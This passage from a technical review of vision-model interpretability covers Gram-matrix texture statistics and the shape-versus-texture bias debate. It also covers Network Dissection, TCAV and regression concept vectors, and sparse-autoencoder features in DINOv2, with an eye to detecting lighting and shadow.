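Researchers could test the connection more directly by finding a direction in the activations that predicts shading, then shifting the activations along it until the predicted shading doubles, without changing the image. Because a pixel's value is the product of albedo and shading, a model that uses this shading estimate to infer surface colour should halve its estimate of albedo. They would have to read the albedo estimate from a later layer, because two probes on the same layer can have overlapping weights, in which case shifting one prediction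 would automatically change the other.

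## How texture is represented and how much models rely on it

Texture consists of statistics over a region of an image, unlike albedo and shading, which have a value at every point. Researchers can compute these statistics from a network's activations.

### Texture as statistics over activations

A layer of a convolutional network has many channels, each of which responds to some local pattern at every position in the image. Let F_i(x) be the activation of channel i at position x. The Gram matrix records how strongly each pair of channels is active in the same places:

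G_ij = (1/N) Σ_x F_i(x) F_j(x)

Here N is the number of positions. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) proposed describing a texture by the Gram matrices of several layers in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*. They left out the factor 1/N, which only rescales the entries.

Suppose channel 1 responds to vertical edges, channel 2 responds to dark spots, and the layer has four positions:

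F_1 = (2, 0, 2, 0)

F_2 = (1, 0, 3, 0)

Then G_11 = (4 + 0 + 4 + 0)/4 = 2, G_22 = (1 + 0 + 9 + 0)/4 = 2.5 and G_12 = (2 + 0 + 6 + 0)/4 = 2. If we shuffle the positions in F_1 and F_2 the same way, so that F_1 becomes (0, 2, 0, 2) and F_2 becomes (0, 3, 0, 1), G_12 is (0 + 6 + 0 + 2)/4, which is still 2. The other entries don't change either, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. But if F_1 keeps its original values, (2, 0, 2, 0), and F_2 becomes (0, 1, 0, 3), G_12 drops to 0. The matrix therefore records that spots occur where edges do, but not where in the image this happens.

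Shuffling the pixels, by contrast, would change the Gram matrix, because each activation depends on how pixels are arranged within a small neighbourhood of the image.

### Rebuilding a texture from its Gram matrices

To test whether these statistics are enough to specify a texture, Gatys and colleagues generated new images that matched them. They ran a texture through VGG-19, a convolutional network trained to recognise objects, and computed its Gram matrices. Then they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels by gradient descent to reduce

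L = Σ_l w_l Σ_ij (G_ij^l − Ĝ_ij^l)²

where G^l is the original texture's Gram matrix at layer l, Ĝ^l is the new image's, and w_l is the layer's weight.

Matching only the lowest layer produced images with little more structure than filtered noise, while matching all layers up to the fourth pooling layer produced natural textures almost indistinguishable from the originals. Early layers constrain how often fine edges and colours occur together. Later layers also constrain how edges join into pebbles or leaves, because they cover larger neighbourhoods.

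Gram matrices do not constrain how an image is arranged beyond the largest neighbourhood their features cover. When Gatys and colleagues used a photograph of a scene as the source, the result kept small regions intact but jumbled their positions. The method also had trouble with brick walls, whose regularity extends across the whole image. *Texture Mixing by Interpolating Deep Statistics via Gaussian Models* (2018) shows similar failures on other textures with long-range structure. A single Gram matrix for a receding pavement would also lose the texture's gradual compression with distance, which DepthCues tests.

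A network can synthesize good textures without having learned about texture. Gatys and colleagues found that synthesis failed when VGG-19 had random weights, and concluded that the learned features were crucial. But *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters* (2016) produced high-quality textures with a single layer of untrained filters. The researchers also calculate the Gram matrix themselves, and VGG-19 does not compute it when classifying an image.

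Gatys and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to name the object in a photograph from the Gram matrix of VGG-19's last pooling layer. The correct category was among its top five guesses 87.7% of the time, compared with 88.6% for the full network, so the overall layout of the activations seems to have added almost nothing. VGG-19 may therefore recognise objects by their texture, although each activation in that layer covers a large part of the image and could itself encode an object's shape.

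Gram matrices are also less useful for research on lighting because they don't separate albedo patterns from shading patterns, so the same gravel would give different matrices at noon and at sunset.

### The cue-conflict test

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks recognise objects by shape or texture, using images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. They made these images by style transfer, which alters a picture until its layout matches one image and its Gram matrices match another's.

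Geirhos and colleagues combined 160 photographs of objects on a white background with 48 photographs of textures to make 1,280 images in which shape and texture conflict. The photographs came from 16 categories, such as bear, bottle and keyboard, and four networks had classified all of them correctly. People saw each combined image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions didn't mention shape or texture.

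The score, called shape bias, counts only the answers that matched one of the two cues:

shape bias = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture)

| Observer | Answers by shape (%) | Answers by texture (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9 | 4.1 |
| AlexNet | 42.9 | 57.1 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2 | 68.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1 | 77.9 |
| VGG-16 | 17.2 | 82.8 |

This experiment tested networks from 2012 to 2015, and its result became the standard account of how convolutional networks differ from people. But the original paper also showed that the texture bias depended on the training data, not just the architecture. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the ImageNet training images in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%.

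They also tested BagNets, networks that can combine information only within small patches. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet had the correct category among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet images. When it was trained and tested on the repainted images, the figure was only 10.0%. A network can therefore do surprisingly well on ordinary ImageNet using only tiny fragments, so training on it does little to encourage learning the shapes of whole objects.

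### Problems with the images and the score

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the test biases networks towards texture and people towards shape. Style transfer applies the new texture to the background as well as the object, and also carries over colours and pieces of contour. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

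The concern about the background has experimental support. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) removed the conflicting texture from the background but left it on the object. Shape bias rose substantially across 86 models, although neither the models nor the objects' outlines had changed.

The images can also be hard to recognise. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked people to identify either the shape or the texture in each image. Agreement among participants, measured with Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture.

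The score does not show how often a model gets either the shape or the texture right. As Kim and colleagues point out, a model that gets the shape right 8% of the time and the texture right 2% of the time has the same shape bias as one with 80% and 20%. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) later tested ResNet-50 on these images in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, and found that 11.7% of its answers matched the shape and 48.4% matched the texture. The resulting shape bias of 19.5% leaves out the roughly 40% of answers that matched neither.

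### How data augmentation changes the bias

Hermann and colleagues looked for the cause of texture bias in how networks are trained. Convolutional networks could learn to classify images whose shape and texture conflicted by shape at least as easily as by texture, so their architecture didn't prevent them from using shape. The researchers suspected random cropping, a standard step that trains the network on a randomly chosen part of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, because a small crop may show a dog's fur but not its outline.

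Replacing random crops with central ones raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. Hermann and colleagues also added colour distortion, blur and noise to the training images. Their reason was that most photographs in large datasets show well-lit scenes, whereas people see objects under much more varied light. The table shows the effect of these changes, with each row including those above it.

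| Change to training | Shape bias (%) | Answers matching shape (%) | Answers matching texture (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 19.5 | 11.7 | 48.4 | 76.6 |
| Colour distortion | 25.8 | 15.3 | 44.2 | 76.9 |
| Blur | 30.7 | 17.2 | 38.8 | 76.8 |
| Noise | 36.1 | 20.1 | 35.5 | 75.9 |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7 | 29.1 | 30.7 | 73.5 |
| More frequent distortion | 55.2 | 33.3 | 27.1 | 72.0 |
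| Longer training | 62.2 | 38.3 | 23.3 | 71.1 |

The share of answers matching the shape more than tripled, so the higher bias wasn't just a result of the network getting worse at texture. But accuracy on ordinary images fell by 5.5 points.

Augmentation also explains why a ResNet-50 trained with SimCLR, whose training objective uses no labels, had a higher shape bias than a network trained on labels (37.0% compared with 21.9%). When Hermann and colleagues trained a network on labels with SimCLR's augmentations, its shape bias was 40.4%. Replacing convolution with local self-attention made little difference to shape bias (20.2% compared with 23.2%).

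### What a network encodes and what its classifier relies on

A network that classifies images by texture may still encode shape. Hermann and colleagues trained linear probes to identify either the shape or the texture of images in which the two conflict; chance accuracy was 6.25%. At AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the probes identified shape 77.9% of the time and texture 65.6% of the time. At the corresponding layer of ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. Both networks had been trained with central crops and classified the images mostly by texture. Shape was harder to decode from later layers, so the networks seem to lose some shape information just before they produce an answer.

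*Shape or Texture* (2021) argues that a network can name the shape in an image without knowing which pixels belong to the object, so it reads out shape pixel by pixel instead. This is a stricter test of what the network encodes about shape, but it doesn't measure how much the classifier depends on that information either.

A small example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose a network's last layer contains two numbers. The first, s, is +1 for the shape of a cat and −1 for the shape of an elephant, and the second, t, is +1 for fur and −1 for elephant skin. The classifier answers "cat" if

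0.2s + 0.8t > 0

For a cat with elephant skin, the result is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the classifier outputs "elephant". A probe that reads s would still identify the shape correctly every time. On ordinary photographs s and t agree, so accuracy on them does not reveal the weights.

If a researcher smooths away the fur on an ordinary cat, t becomes 0, the result is 0.2, and the classifier still answers "cat". The same classifier therefore looks strongly biased towards texture when the cues conflict but doesn't need texture when shape is available. This matters for interpreting Burgert and colleagues' results, because they removed cues instead of setting them against each other.

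### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues used 800 ImageNet photographs from the same 16 categories as the cue-conflict test. They cut each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt the object's overall shape. A 6 by 6 grid disrupted local shape as well. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from written category names instead of icons.

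The table shows the percentage of original accuracy that each observer kept. ViT, DeiT and Swin are transformers trained on category labels, and ConvNeXtV2 is a newer convolutional network.

| Observer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| CLIP (transformer) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |
| DeiT | 93.8 | 73.0 | 92.6 | 96.9 |
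| Swin | 92.4 | 71.3 | 90.6 | 94.1 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture, so their differences show how much depends on training. However, modern training includes pasting rectangles from one image into another, which may have prepared the network for shuffled image pieces.

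I don't think the comparison between shape and texture is fair, because the researchers removed much more of the shape than of the texture. By their measurements, a bilateral filter with nearly the same settings left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. I would expect even a network that relied on both equally to lose more accuracy after shuffling.

Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces. As a control, Burgert and colleagues drew the edges of an 8 by 8 grid onto images without moving anything. This alone reduced the basic ResNet-50's score to 54%, compared with 7% for the full shuffle. For ConvNeXtV2, the scores were 91% and 35%. Artificial edges therefore account for a good part of ResNet-50's loss, but not most of ConvNeXtV2's.

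Some of the dispute is over definitions. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture filled with bottles as a texture, although each bottle has a shape, while Burgert and colleagues count the contours of an object's parts as local shape. Both sets of results are compatible with a basic ResNet-50 that relies heavily on small-scale patterns, whether those patterns are called texture or local shape.

How much a model relies on texture also depends on the task. Burgert and colleagues found that smoothing texture hurt the performance of a ResNet-50 trained on satellite images much more than that of networks trained on everyday photographs. In satellite images, fields and residential areas often differ in surface pattern and have no characteristic outline. Even within ImageNet, recognition of categories such as zebra, corn and stone wall depended unusually little on local shape.

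### Current encoders

Kim and colleagues replaced the conflicting images with images that show each cue by itself. Their test has ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks, and ten that people recognise by texture, such as strawberries. The model ranks all the ImageNet categories for each image, and its sensitivity to a cue is the average of 1/r, where r is the rank of the correct category. For example, an image whose correct category ranks second scores 0.5. Texture preference is texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities.

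ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.77 on the old images and 0.49 on the new ones. The new images don't put shape and texture in conflict, and the balance between the two depends on which categories the researchers chose, so the lower figure doesn't show that the model would favor shape if they did conflict. All the OpenCLIP and DINOv2 models showed a statistically significant preference for shape on the new images, but only one of three OpenCLIP models did on the old ones.

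Training with language may encourage models to use shape. CLIP came closest to people in the suppression test, and Burgert and colleagues cite *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) for the finding that vision-language models use shape more as people do. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a similar shift on small conflicting images after adding language guidance to ordinary training. CLIP also learned from far more images than the classifiers did, so its result can't be attributed to language alone.

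Doshi and colleagues devised a test that a model can't pass more easily by smoothing or ignoring texture. They used a diffusion model to generate sets of 16 square pieces that form one animal, such as a wolf, in one arrangement and a different animal, such as an elephant, in another. Much as in the shuffled Gram-matrix example, both pictures contain the same local patterns in different places. A model scores a point only if it names both animals in a pair correctly. With nine possible animals, guessing would succeed once in 81 pairs.

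| Model | Training | Pairs correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP (ViT-B/16) | image-text matching | 77.8 |
| EVA-CLIP (G/14) | image-text matching | 77.8 |
| DINOv2 (B/14) | self-supervised | 61.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | category labels | 23.6 |
| ResNet-50 | category labels | 16.7 |
| BagNet-33 | category labels, small patches only | 5.5 |

SigLIP and the label-trained ViT have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet (75.0% and 76.4%), yet their scores here differ by 54 points. Part of the difference could come from how they classify images, since SigLIP matches the picture to written category names and the ViT uses an ImageNet classifier. The BagNet's low score suggests that patterns along the seams between pieces don't reveal the correct answer.

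Training on repainted images raised shape bias but had little or no effect on this score. A network can evidently learn to ignore misleading texture without learning how the parts of an object fit together.

To find out how DINOv2 succeeds, Doshi and colleagues restricted its self-attention one block at a time. The score fell sharply when each patch could draw information only from patches one or two steps away, especially when the restricted block was in the middle of the network, but it barely changed when each patch could draw only from more distant ones. The ViT trained on labels depended less on distant patches.

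They also compared activations for pairs of pictures. In EVA-CLIP's early layers, a wolf and an elephant made from the same pieces had more similar activations than two wolves made from different pieces. By the last layers, the two wolves were more similar, and sharing pieces no longer made pictures of different animals more similar. In ResNet-50, pictures made from the same pieces had the most similar activations in every layer.

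However, comparing overall similarity can miss information that a probe would find. DINOv2 does well on these rearranged animals, and Odonnat and colleagues' linear probes identified most textures correctly from a larger version of the model. An encoder can support recognition by shape and still retain detailed information about texture.

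## Finding a concept from labelled examples

The probes in the previous section found shape and texture in the same layers, but they don't show which units carry a concept or whether a particular class depends on it. Two methods use labelled examples to answer these questions. Network Dissection checks whether a single unit responds to a concept. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) finds a direction for the concept in the activations of a whole layer and measures whether moving along it would raise a class score.

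Both methods need a person to choose the concept in advance and supply images of it, which is easy for stripes but hard for shadow.

### Matching single units to labelled regions

A unit, in Bau, Zhou and colleagues' *Network Dissection* (2017), is one channel of a convolutional layer. The researchers compare the map of each unit's activations with Broden, a collection of images with labelled regions, in four steps:

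1. Run every image through the network and collect the unit's values at all positions.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of those values exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and keep the positions that reach the threshold. These form the mask M.
4. Compare M with the labelled region L of each concept:

IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

IoU stands for intersection over union, and the sums run over all images that have labels of the relevant category. Suppose the masks cover 1,000 pixels in total, the regions labelled "striped" cover 3,000, and 400 pixels are in both. The union is 3,600 pixels, so the score is 0.11. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector if its score exceeds 0.04, and they give it the label with the highest score. This cut-off is lenient, because a mask and a labelled region of the same size would pass with an overlap of 8%.

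Broden has labels for 468 scenes, 584 objects, 234 parts of objects, 32 materials, 47 textures and 11 colours. It has no category for illumination, shading or shadow. Some of its objects, such as table lamps, give off light, but a lamp detector could respond equally to a lamp that is off. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit matching a concept missing from Broden will score poorly. A shadow detector might even be mislabelled as a detector for black, because every pixel in Broden has a colour name and pixels in deep shadow could well be labelled black.

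Adding a shadow label to Broden would not fully solve the problem. Each unit's mask covers only about 0.5% of all pixels, so if shadows covered 20%, a mask lying entirely within them would still score only about 0.5/20 = 0.025, which is below the cut-off. The method therefore can't identify a detector for anything that covers more than about an eighth of the pixels, and illumination usually covers far more than that.

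The method is better suited to texture. In AlexNet, colour and texture detectors dominated the first two layers, while more detectors for objects and their parts appeared in the fifth. Networks trained without labels had many texture detectors but few object detectors. One network trained to colour black-and-white pictures had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its input contained no colour. However, Broden's texture labels cover whole images, so a high score doesn't show that a unit can locate a texture within a picture. Also, among the units that people could interpret, human raters found the method's label descriptive for only 37% in the first layer, compared with 71% in the fifth.

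Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units match concepts better than random mixtures of units do. They replaced the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with random mixtures of those units, using a rotation that preserves all the information. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, so training seems to align some concepts with single units. But a network may spread other concepts over many units, and Network Dissection would miss those.

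### Testing whether a class depends on a concept

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, use TCAV to find a combination of units that represents a concept. To find a direction for "striped", they collect images of striped things and a set of random images, then train a linear probe to separate the two sets by their activations at one layer. The probe's weights, scaled to length 1, are the concept vector v.

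The next step is to calculate how the network's score for a class, such as "zebra", would respond to a small move along v:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the activation for image x, and h is the part of the network that turns this activation into the zebra score. The gradient ∇h measures how much the score would change with each entry of the activation. If the gradient is (3, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then S = 1.8 − 0.8 = 1.0, so a small step along v would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra images for which S is positive, so it is 0.72 if S is positive for 72 of 100 zebra images.

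A score of 0.72 means little by itself, because even a random direction can score well above or below 0.5. Zebra photographs often have similar gradients, so the derivative along a random direction can have the same sign on most of them. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) describes an extreme case in which no non-linear step follows the layer. The gradient is then identical for every image, so any single vector scores exactly 0 or 1.

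To interpret the score, researchers can compare it with the scores of meaningless vectors. They split random images into two sets, train a vector to separate them, and repeat this many times. A score of 0.72 is unremarkable if the resulting scores range from 0.25 to 0.80, but it is good evidence that the class is sensitive to stripes if they all fall between 0.45 and 0.55. In the original procedure, which is slightly different, Kim and colleagues keep the same striped images but choose new random ones for each run, typically for 500 runs, and test whether the average score differs from 0.5.

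At one layer of GoogLeNet, the "dotted" concept had a high score for zebras but failed this test because the result was not stable enough. Among the vectors that passed, "striped" was always the most important texture for zebras.

Kim and colleagues also checked TCAV against networks whose behaviour they could measure independently. They trained four networks on pictures with captions written in the image, with a different proportion of wrong captions for each network. They then removed the captions to see how much each network's accuracy depended on the picture. The TCAV scores for "picture" and "caption" closely matched these results.

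Unlike a probe's accuracy, the TCAV score depends on how the class score responds to the concept. But TCAV doesn't change the activation. It uses a derivative, which estimates only the effect of a very small change. The score counts positive derivatives regardless of their size, so 72 tiny ones count as much as 72 large ones. TCAV also requires a class score, which DINOv2 doesn't produce. A researcher could fit a shadow vector to DINOv2's activations but would have to add a classifier before running TCAV.

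### Fitting a measured quantity

A concept set only divides images into those that have the concept and those that don't, even when the concept is a matter of degree. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021), for example, lists high contrast and low contrast as two separate concepts, although they are ends of one scale. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, instead fit a vector to a measured quantity c:

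c ≈ v · f(x)

Fitting v by least squares minimises the total squared difference between the two sides. The vector then points in the direction in which the measurement increases fastest, and the derivative of the class score along v is the same as in TCAV.

Graziani and colleagues applied this to a network that distinguishes tumour from healthy tissue in microscope images. They measured the size, shape and texture of cell nuclei in 300 image patches. The texture measures included contrast, which is high when neighbouring pixels differ strongly, and correlation, which is high when one pixel's brightness predicts its neighbour's.

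They also proposed a score that takes into account both the quality of the fit and the size of the derivatives:

Br = R² × (μ / σ)

R² is the share of the variation in c that the vector explains, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the derivatives. If R² is 0.8, μ is 0.3 and σ is 0.6, then Br is 0.4. The researchers then divide all the scores by the largest absolute value, so they fall between −1 and 1.

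Contrast had a TCAV score of 0.75 and a Br of 0.25, so higher contrast pushed the network towards "tumour". Correlation had the opposite and stronger effect, with a TCAV score of 0.1 and a Br of −1. Br, the new score, was most useful for a shape measure called the Euler coefficient, whose vector was so unstable that it may have been a random direction. Br includes R², which was close to zero for this measure, so Br was also close to zero. TCAV has no R² term, and its test gave a borderline p-value of 0.01 for the same measure.

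Regression suits light particularly well because a renderer can supply exact measurements, such as the brightness of a lamp or the share of the floor in shadow. Compass directions of 359° and 1° are almost the same but numerically far apart, and fitting the sine and cosine of the angle separately avoids this problem. The researcher should also calculate R² on images not used in the fit, because a vector with thousands of weights can fit 300 measurements perfectly even if the model doesn't represent the property being measured.

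### The trouble with a set of shadow photographs

Suppose a researcher collects 50 photographs with strong cast shadows and 50 random ones. Most of the shadow photographs will show sunny outdoor scenes, often with blue sky, high contrast and low sun. Many of the random ones will show rooms or cloudy days. A classifier can separate the two sets using brightness, weather or time of day, and the researcher may mistake the resulting vector for one that represents shadow.

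Suppose we apply TCAV to a layer that contains two numbers, one for cast shadow and one for sunshine. If every shadow photograph is sunny and the random photographs have neither shadow nor sunshine, the activations are (1, 1) and (0, 0), and the fitted vector is about (0.71, 0.71). Suppose also that the score for the class "beach" rises with sunshine and does not depend on shadow, so that its gradient is (0, 2). The derivative along the fitted vector is then about 1.4 on every beach photograph, so the TCAV score for "shadow" is 1, even though shadow has no effect on the class.

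Redrawing the random images 500 times doesn't reveal the mistake, because every run uses the same sunny photographs. High accuracy doesn't rule it out either. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that accurate concept vectors often rely heavily on features that accompany the concept. It compared them with deliberately misaligned vectors, which were trained to detect those features instead of the concept.

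Using two pictures of the same scene under different lights removes most of the problem. Suppose the activation is the sum of a part c for the contents of the scene and a part that depends on the amount of shadow s:

a₁ − a₂ = (c + s₁u) − (c + s₂u) = (s₁ − s₂)u

The objects, the season and the type of place are in c, which cancels, leaving the shadow direction u. Real networks are not this additive, so the differences vary from scene to scene, but averaging them over many scenes keeps what they have in common. The multi-light photographs used in the relighting tests could provide such pairs. Renderers offer more control. For example, *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) renders twelve 3D models while changing only the direction and height of the sun.

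Pairs don't remove everything, because a new light usually changes the overall brightness too. A researcher could estimate a brightness direction e, of length 1, from pairs that differ only in exposure, and subtract it from the shadow vector:

v′ = v − (v · e)e

In the example above, if e were (0, 1), this would leave only the first number. Another control would be to paint a dark patch on the floor, as large and dark as the shadow, where no light in the scene could cast one. A vector that responds equally to the patch and the shadow probably represents dark patches rather than shadows.

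### How much depends on the example images

Even for ordinary objects, concept vectors depend heavily on the choice of images. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) analysed one scene classifier using labelled images from ADE20k and Pascal, two parts of the Broden dataset. Network Dissection gave 60 of 123 units very different labels depending on which of the two was used. For example, it labelled one unit a pool-table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal.

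For TCAV, they trained vectors for 32 concepts on each source and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was only about 0.08 (0.078 in the paper's text and 0.087 in a table). Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero. Yet the vectors classified their concepts well, with an average AUC of 92.0% on ADE20k and 88.1% on Pascal.

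Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the sources are responsible. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12.0% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images. The difference between the vectors may also matter less than it seems, because two vectors can differ mainly in directions along which the activations hardly vary and still sort images in much the same way. Testing each vector on the other source's images would show how differently they sort them.

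The choice of images without the concept also matters. Nicolson and colleagues trained vectors for medical features in photographs of skin lesions. With random images for comparison, accuracy was only 50% to 65%. Using images that experts had marked as lacking the feature raised accuracy to between 60% and 75%. But the vectors for opposite features, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were then often the most similar. The researchers think this is because each pair shared the same comparison images, and they concluded that neither set of vectors gave meaningful TCAV scores.

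Variation from the random choice of images is easier to deal with. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that under mild assumptions the variance of a concept vector falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random images. The TCAV score may not stabilize in the same way, because it counts only the signs of the derivatives. If the derivative is close to zero for 30 of 100 zebra images, a tiny change in the vector can shift the score by as much as 0.30. Wenkmann and Garreau note that a score can be 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another, and show that averaging over s independent runs reduces the variance in proportion to 1/s.

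### Layers, related concepts and position

Nicolson and colleagues also measured how often a concept appears to help a class at one layer and hurt it at another. Their consistency score is 1 if the TCAV scores from all layers are on the same side of the random baseline and 0 if they split evenly. With eight layers, a split of six to two gives 0.5. The score averaged 0.868 for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and 0.841 for a small network trained on Elements, a synthetic dataset of coloured and patterned shapes. Most layers agreed, but 14% of the ResNet-50 scores and 23% of the Elements scores were 0.5 or lower.

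Disagreement between layers doesn't necessarily mean that a vector is bad. In the ResNet-50, stripes raised the scores for tiger and leopard at a late layer but had no clear effect earlier, although the stripe vectors were more than 96% accurate at every layer tested. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that different layers represent different aspects of stripes. *GCAV* (2025) combines the layers into a single vector and reports more consistent scores, but if the layers do encode different things, combining them may hide the difference.

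Related concepts are harder to separate. In one version of Elements, triangles were the only red shapes. "Red" then had a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although the network probably did not rely on colour, since it classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of both concept vectors and probes, in which a concept's score includes the contribution of concepts correlated with it. The example images of red presumably contained only triangles, so the high score could come from the examples as well as from the network.

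*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) trains concept vectors with a penalty when they are not perpendicular to one another. Adding or removing one concept then did not affect correlated ones. For shadow and darkness, perpendicular vectors may be the wrong goal, because a cast shadow always makes a surface darker.

Finally, a concept vector can depend on where the concept appears in the image. TCAV normally treats each channel at each location as a separate entry, so a vector trained on stripes at the left of the image mostly represents stripes there. Nicolson and colleagues used position-specific vectors to show that their network's score for "striped triangles on the left" was sensitive to stripes on the left but often not to stripes on the right.

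The closest thing to a shadow in their tests was the black border around some of the skin photographs. The vector for this border was concentrated at the top of the image, and randomly flipping the example images improved the vector's accuracy. Outdoor shadows mostly fall on the ground, so a vector trained on ordinary photographs could easily come to represent "dark near the bottom" instead. Flipping would help here too, but it would also make sunlight appear to come from below. Rendering shadows on walls, tables and ceilings would vary their position while keeping the lighting physically possible.

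## Finding lighting concepts without labels, using sparse autoencoders

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on unlabelled activations to find recurring patterns, then work out what each pattern means. They don't have to choose a concept in advance, as they would for a concept vector, so an SAE could find a lighting feature that nobody was looking for. However, somebody still has to name the feature, usually after looking at a handful of images.

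### Rebuilding an activation from a few entries

An SAE turns an activation x into a list of strengths z, most of them zero, and uses z to compute an approximation x̂ of the original:

z = TopK(W_e x + b)

x̂ = D z

The weights W_e and the constants b give one score for every entry in a large dictionary. TopK keeps the K highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each column of D is a dictionary entry, which is a direction in activation space, so D z adds up K entries in proportion to their strengths. Training adjusts W_e, b and D to reduce the reconstruction loss:

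L = ‖x − x̂‖²

The dictionary usually has many more entries than x has numbers, because researchers suspect that networks pack more properties into a layer than it has units. This can work if only a few of the properties are present at a time. Illumination fits that assumption less well than stripes do, because every patch of a photograph is lit somehow, while most patches have no stripes. For each patch, an SAE has to use some of its K entries for the light, mix the light into its entries for surfaces and objects, or leave it out of the reconstruction.

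Suppose an activation has two numbers and the dictionary has three entries: (1, 0) for darkness, (0, 1) for a soft edge and (0.6, 0.8) for a cast shadow. Let K be 1, let b be 0 and let the rows of W_e equal the entries. The activation (1.2, 1.6) then gets scores of 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. TopK keeps only the third, and the decoder returns 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), which matches the activation exactly. An SAE with only the first two entries and K = 2 would also reconstruct it exactly, by adding 1.2 times the darkness entry to 1.6 times the soft-edge entry. The vision model is the same in both cases, so whether an SAE contains a shadow feature depends partly on the size of its dictionary and on K.

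### Shadow among DINOv2's depth cues

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained an SAE with 32,000 entries on a base-size DINOv2 with four register tokens. They used 1.4 million ImageNet images. The model produces 261 tokens for each image, and each token consists of 768 numbers. The SAE used about eight entries per token and accounted for more than 88% of the variation in the activations.

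To find the features that matter for judging depth, they started from a linear probe that predicts depth from DINOv2's tokens. If w holds the probe's weights and d_k is the dictionary entry for feature k, then

importance of k = (average strength of k) × (w · d_k)

A feature ranks highly if it often activates strongly and its direction has a large effect on the prediction. The depth probe used a smaller share of the dictionary than the probes for classifying images or dividing them into regions.

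Fel and colleagues then altered images to remove or preserve particular depth cues, and recorded how the most important features responded. They used a local median blur to suppress shadows, a smoothing filter that keeps outlines, and a high-pass filter to emphasise perspective lines. When they plotted the features so that those with similar responses were close together, three clusters appeared. They named these after examining the responses and some example images:

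- Perspective features respond to converging lines.
- Shadow features respond to soft gradients of light and to cast shadows.
- Frequency features respond to abrupt changes in fine detail, such as the border between a smooth region and a textured one.

Shadow is therefore one of the three families, and texture contributes to another. The clusters are better supported than their names. A median blur removes fine texture and small shadows but hardly changes the inside of a large shadow, so a feature that weakens under it could be responding to texture. Fel and colleagues also note that some depth features combine several cues. The importance score depends on the depth probe's weights, so it shows that shadow-like features help a probe predict depth, not that DINOv2 itself estimates depth from shadows.

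### Illumination features on register tokens

Fel and colleagues also measured where each feature is active. For every feature they calculated the share p_i of its activity at token position i, and from this the entropy:

H = −Σ p_i log p_i

A feature equally active at all 261 positions has an entropy of about 8 bits, and one equally active on the four register tokens and nowhere else has 2 bits. Most features had high entropy, but hundreds were active only on the register tokens. Only one feature was active only on the class token, and its strength did not depend on the image.

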